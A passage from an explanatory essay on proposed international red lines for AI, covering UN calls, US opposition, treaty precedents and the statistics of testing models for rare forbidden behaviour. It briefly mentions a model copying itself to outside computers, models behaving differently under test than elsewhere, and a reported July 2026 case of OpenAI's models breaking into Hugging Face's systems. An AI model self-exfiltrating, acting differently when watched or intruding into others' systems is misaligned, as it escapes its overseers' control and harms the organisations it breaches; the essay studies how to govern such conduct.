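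Supporters of an international agreement argue that an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control would not stop at a border, so one country's ban protects its people only partly. They also argue that a developer that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while a common limit would bind both. Finally, they doubt there will be time to react after the first disaster, a worry much like Collingridge's about waiting until control is hard.

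Supporters of the call can point to treaties between rivals, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Leading developers had also promised in Seoul in May 2024 to define the risks they would consider intolerable, so supporters were partly asking governments to turn the companies' limits into common, enforceable ones.

By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation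 to set up guardrails for AI*). He urged them to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*), so even on his timetable they would miss the original deadline.

The biggest obstacle is the United States, where most leading developers are based. Exactly a year after the call, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Other countries could still agree on red lines for models sold in their own markets, as the EU does, but they would have much less influence over a model that an American company uses only internally.

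The UN does have a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set these up in August 2025, a month before the call. Internationally, evidence gathering has started before any ban, which is the reverse of the EU's order.

### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

Proposals for red lines mix bans on what people do with AI and bans on what AI systems can do or actually do. The difference matters for enforcement. An employer who monitors staff with emotion recognition breaks a ban on a use, and an inspector can establish this from the employer's conduct without measuring how capable the software is.

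At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses, and that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. To apply these, a regulator needs a test and must know how large a loss is "serious" and how much help is "substantial".

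The result can also depend on how the regulator runs the test. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at a simulated attack, and a treaty limits the chance of success in a test to 10 per cent. The model is under the limit if the test allows one attempt, but with 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, far over the limit. Better tools or a more skilled tester can change the result too, so two governments could test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it is legal.

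A ban on behaviour, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, does not require regulators to work out what the model could do, but rare behaviour is hard to find. If a model does something forbidden once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A regulator would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A model that handles a million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which may not be true.

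A limit on computing power, like the one the AI Act uses to presume systemic risk, is much easier to check. But developers learn to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a fixed limit will let increasingly capable models through.

### Drawing the line before anyone can measure it

Supporters of red lines can reply that governments need not wait for perfect tests. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war without any inspectors to enforce it. A ban on possessing the weapons was much harder, and it followed once states had worked out how to check compliance. They agreed to it in a 1993 convention, which took effect in 1997 and requires declarations and inspections.

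The example supports their case less than it seems to, because the second step took about 70 years. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. A ban without a way to check compliance can establish that something is unacceptable, but a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to comply.

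A better version of the reply is to ban flagrant cases first and let experts work out the borderline ones later. The EU has more or less done this with intimate images, since dedicated nudification apps are already illegal while the Commission is still consulting on what other companies must do. The same approach could work for some behaviour of advanced AI. Nobody needed an agreed threshold to see that OpenAI's models should not have broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

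It is easier to recognise a breach afterwards than to prevent one, and a developer needs to know before releasing a model whether it would breach a ban. Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley helped to organise the call, has argued that developers should have to show that their systems will not do so. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as approval rules for medical devices put it on manufacturers, and give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as proof, because otherwise even a careless developer could claim to have supplied it.
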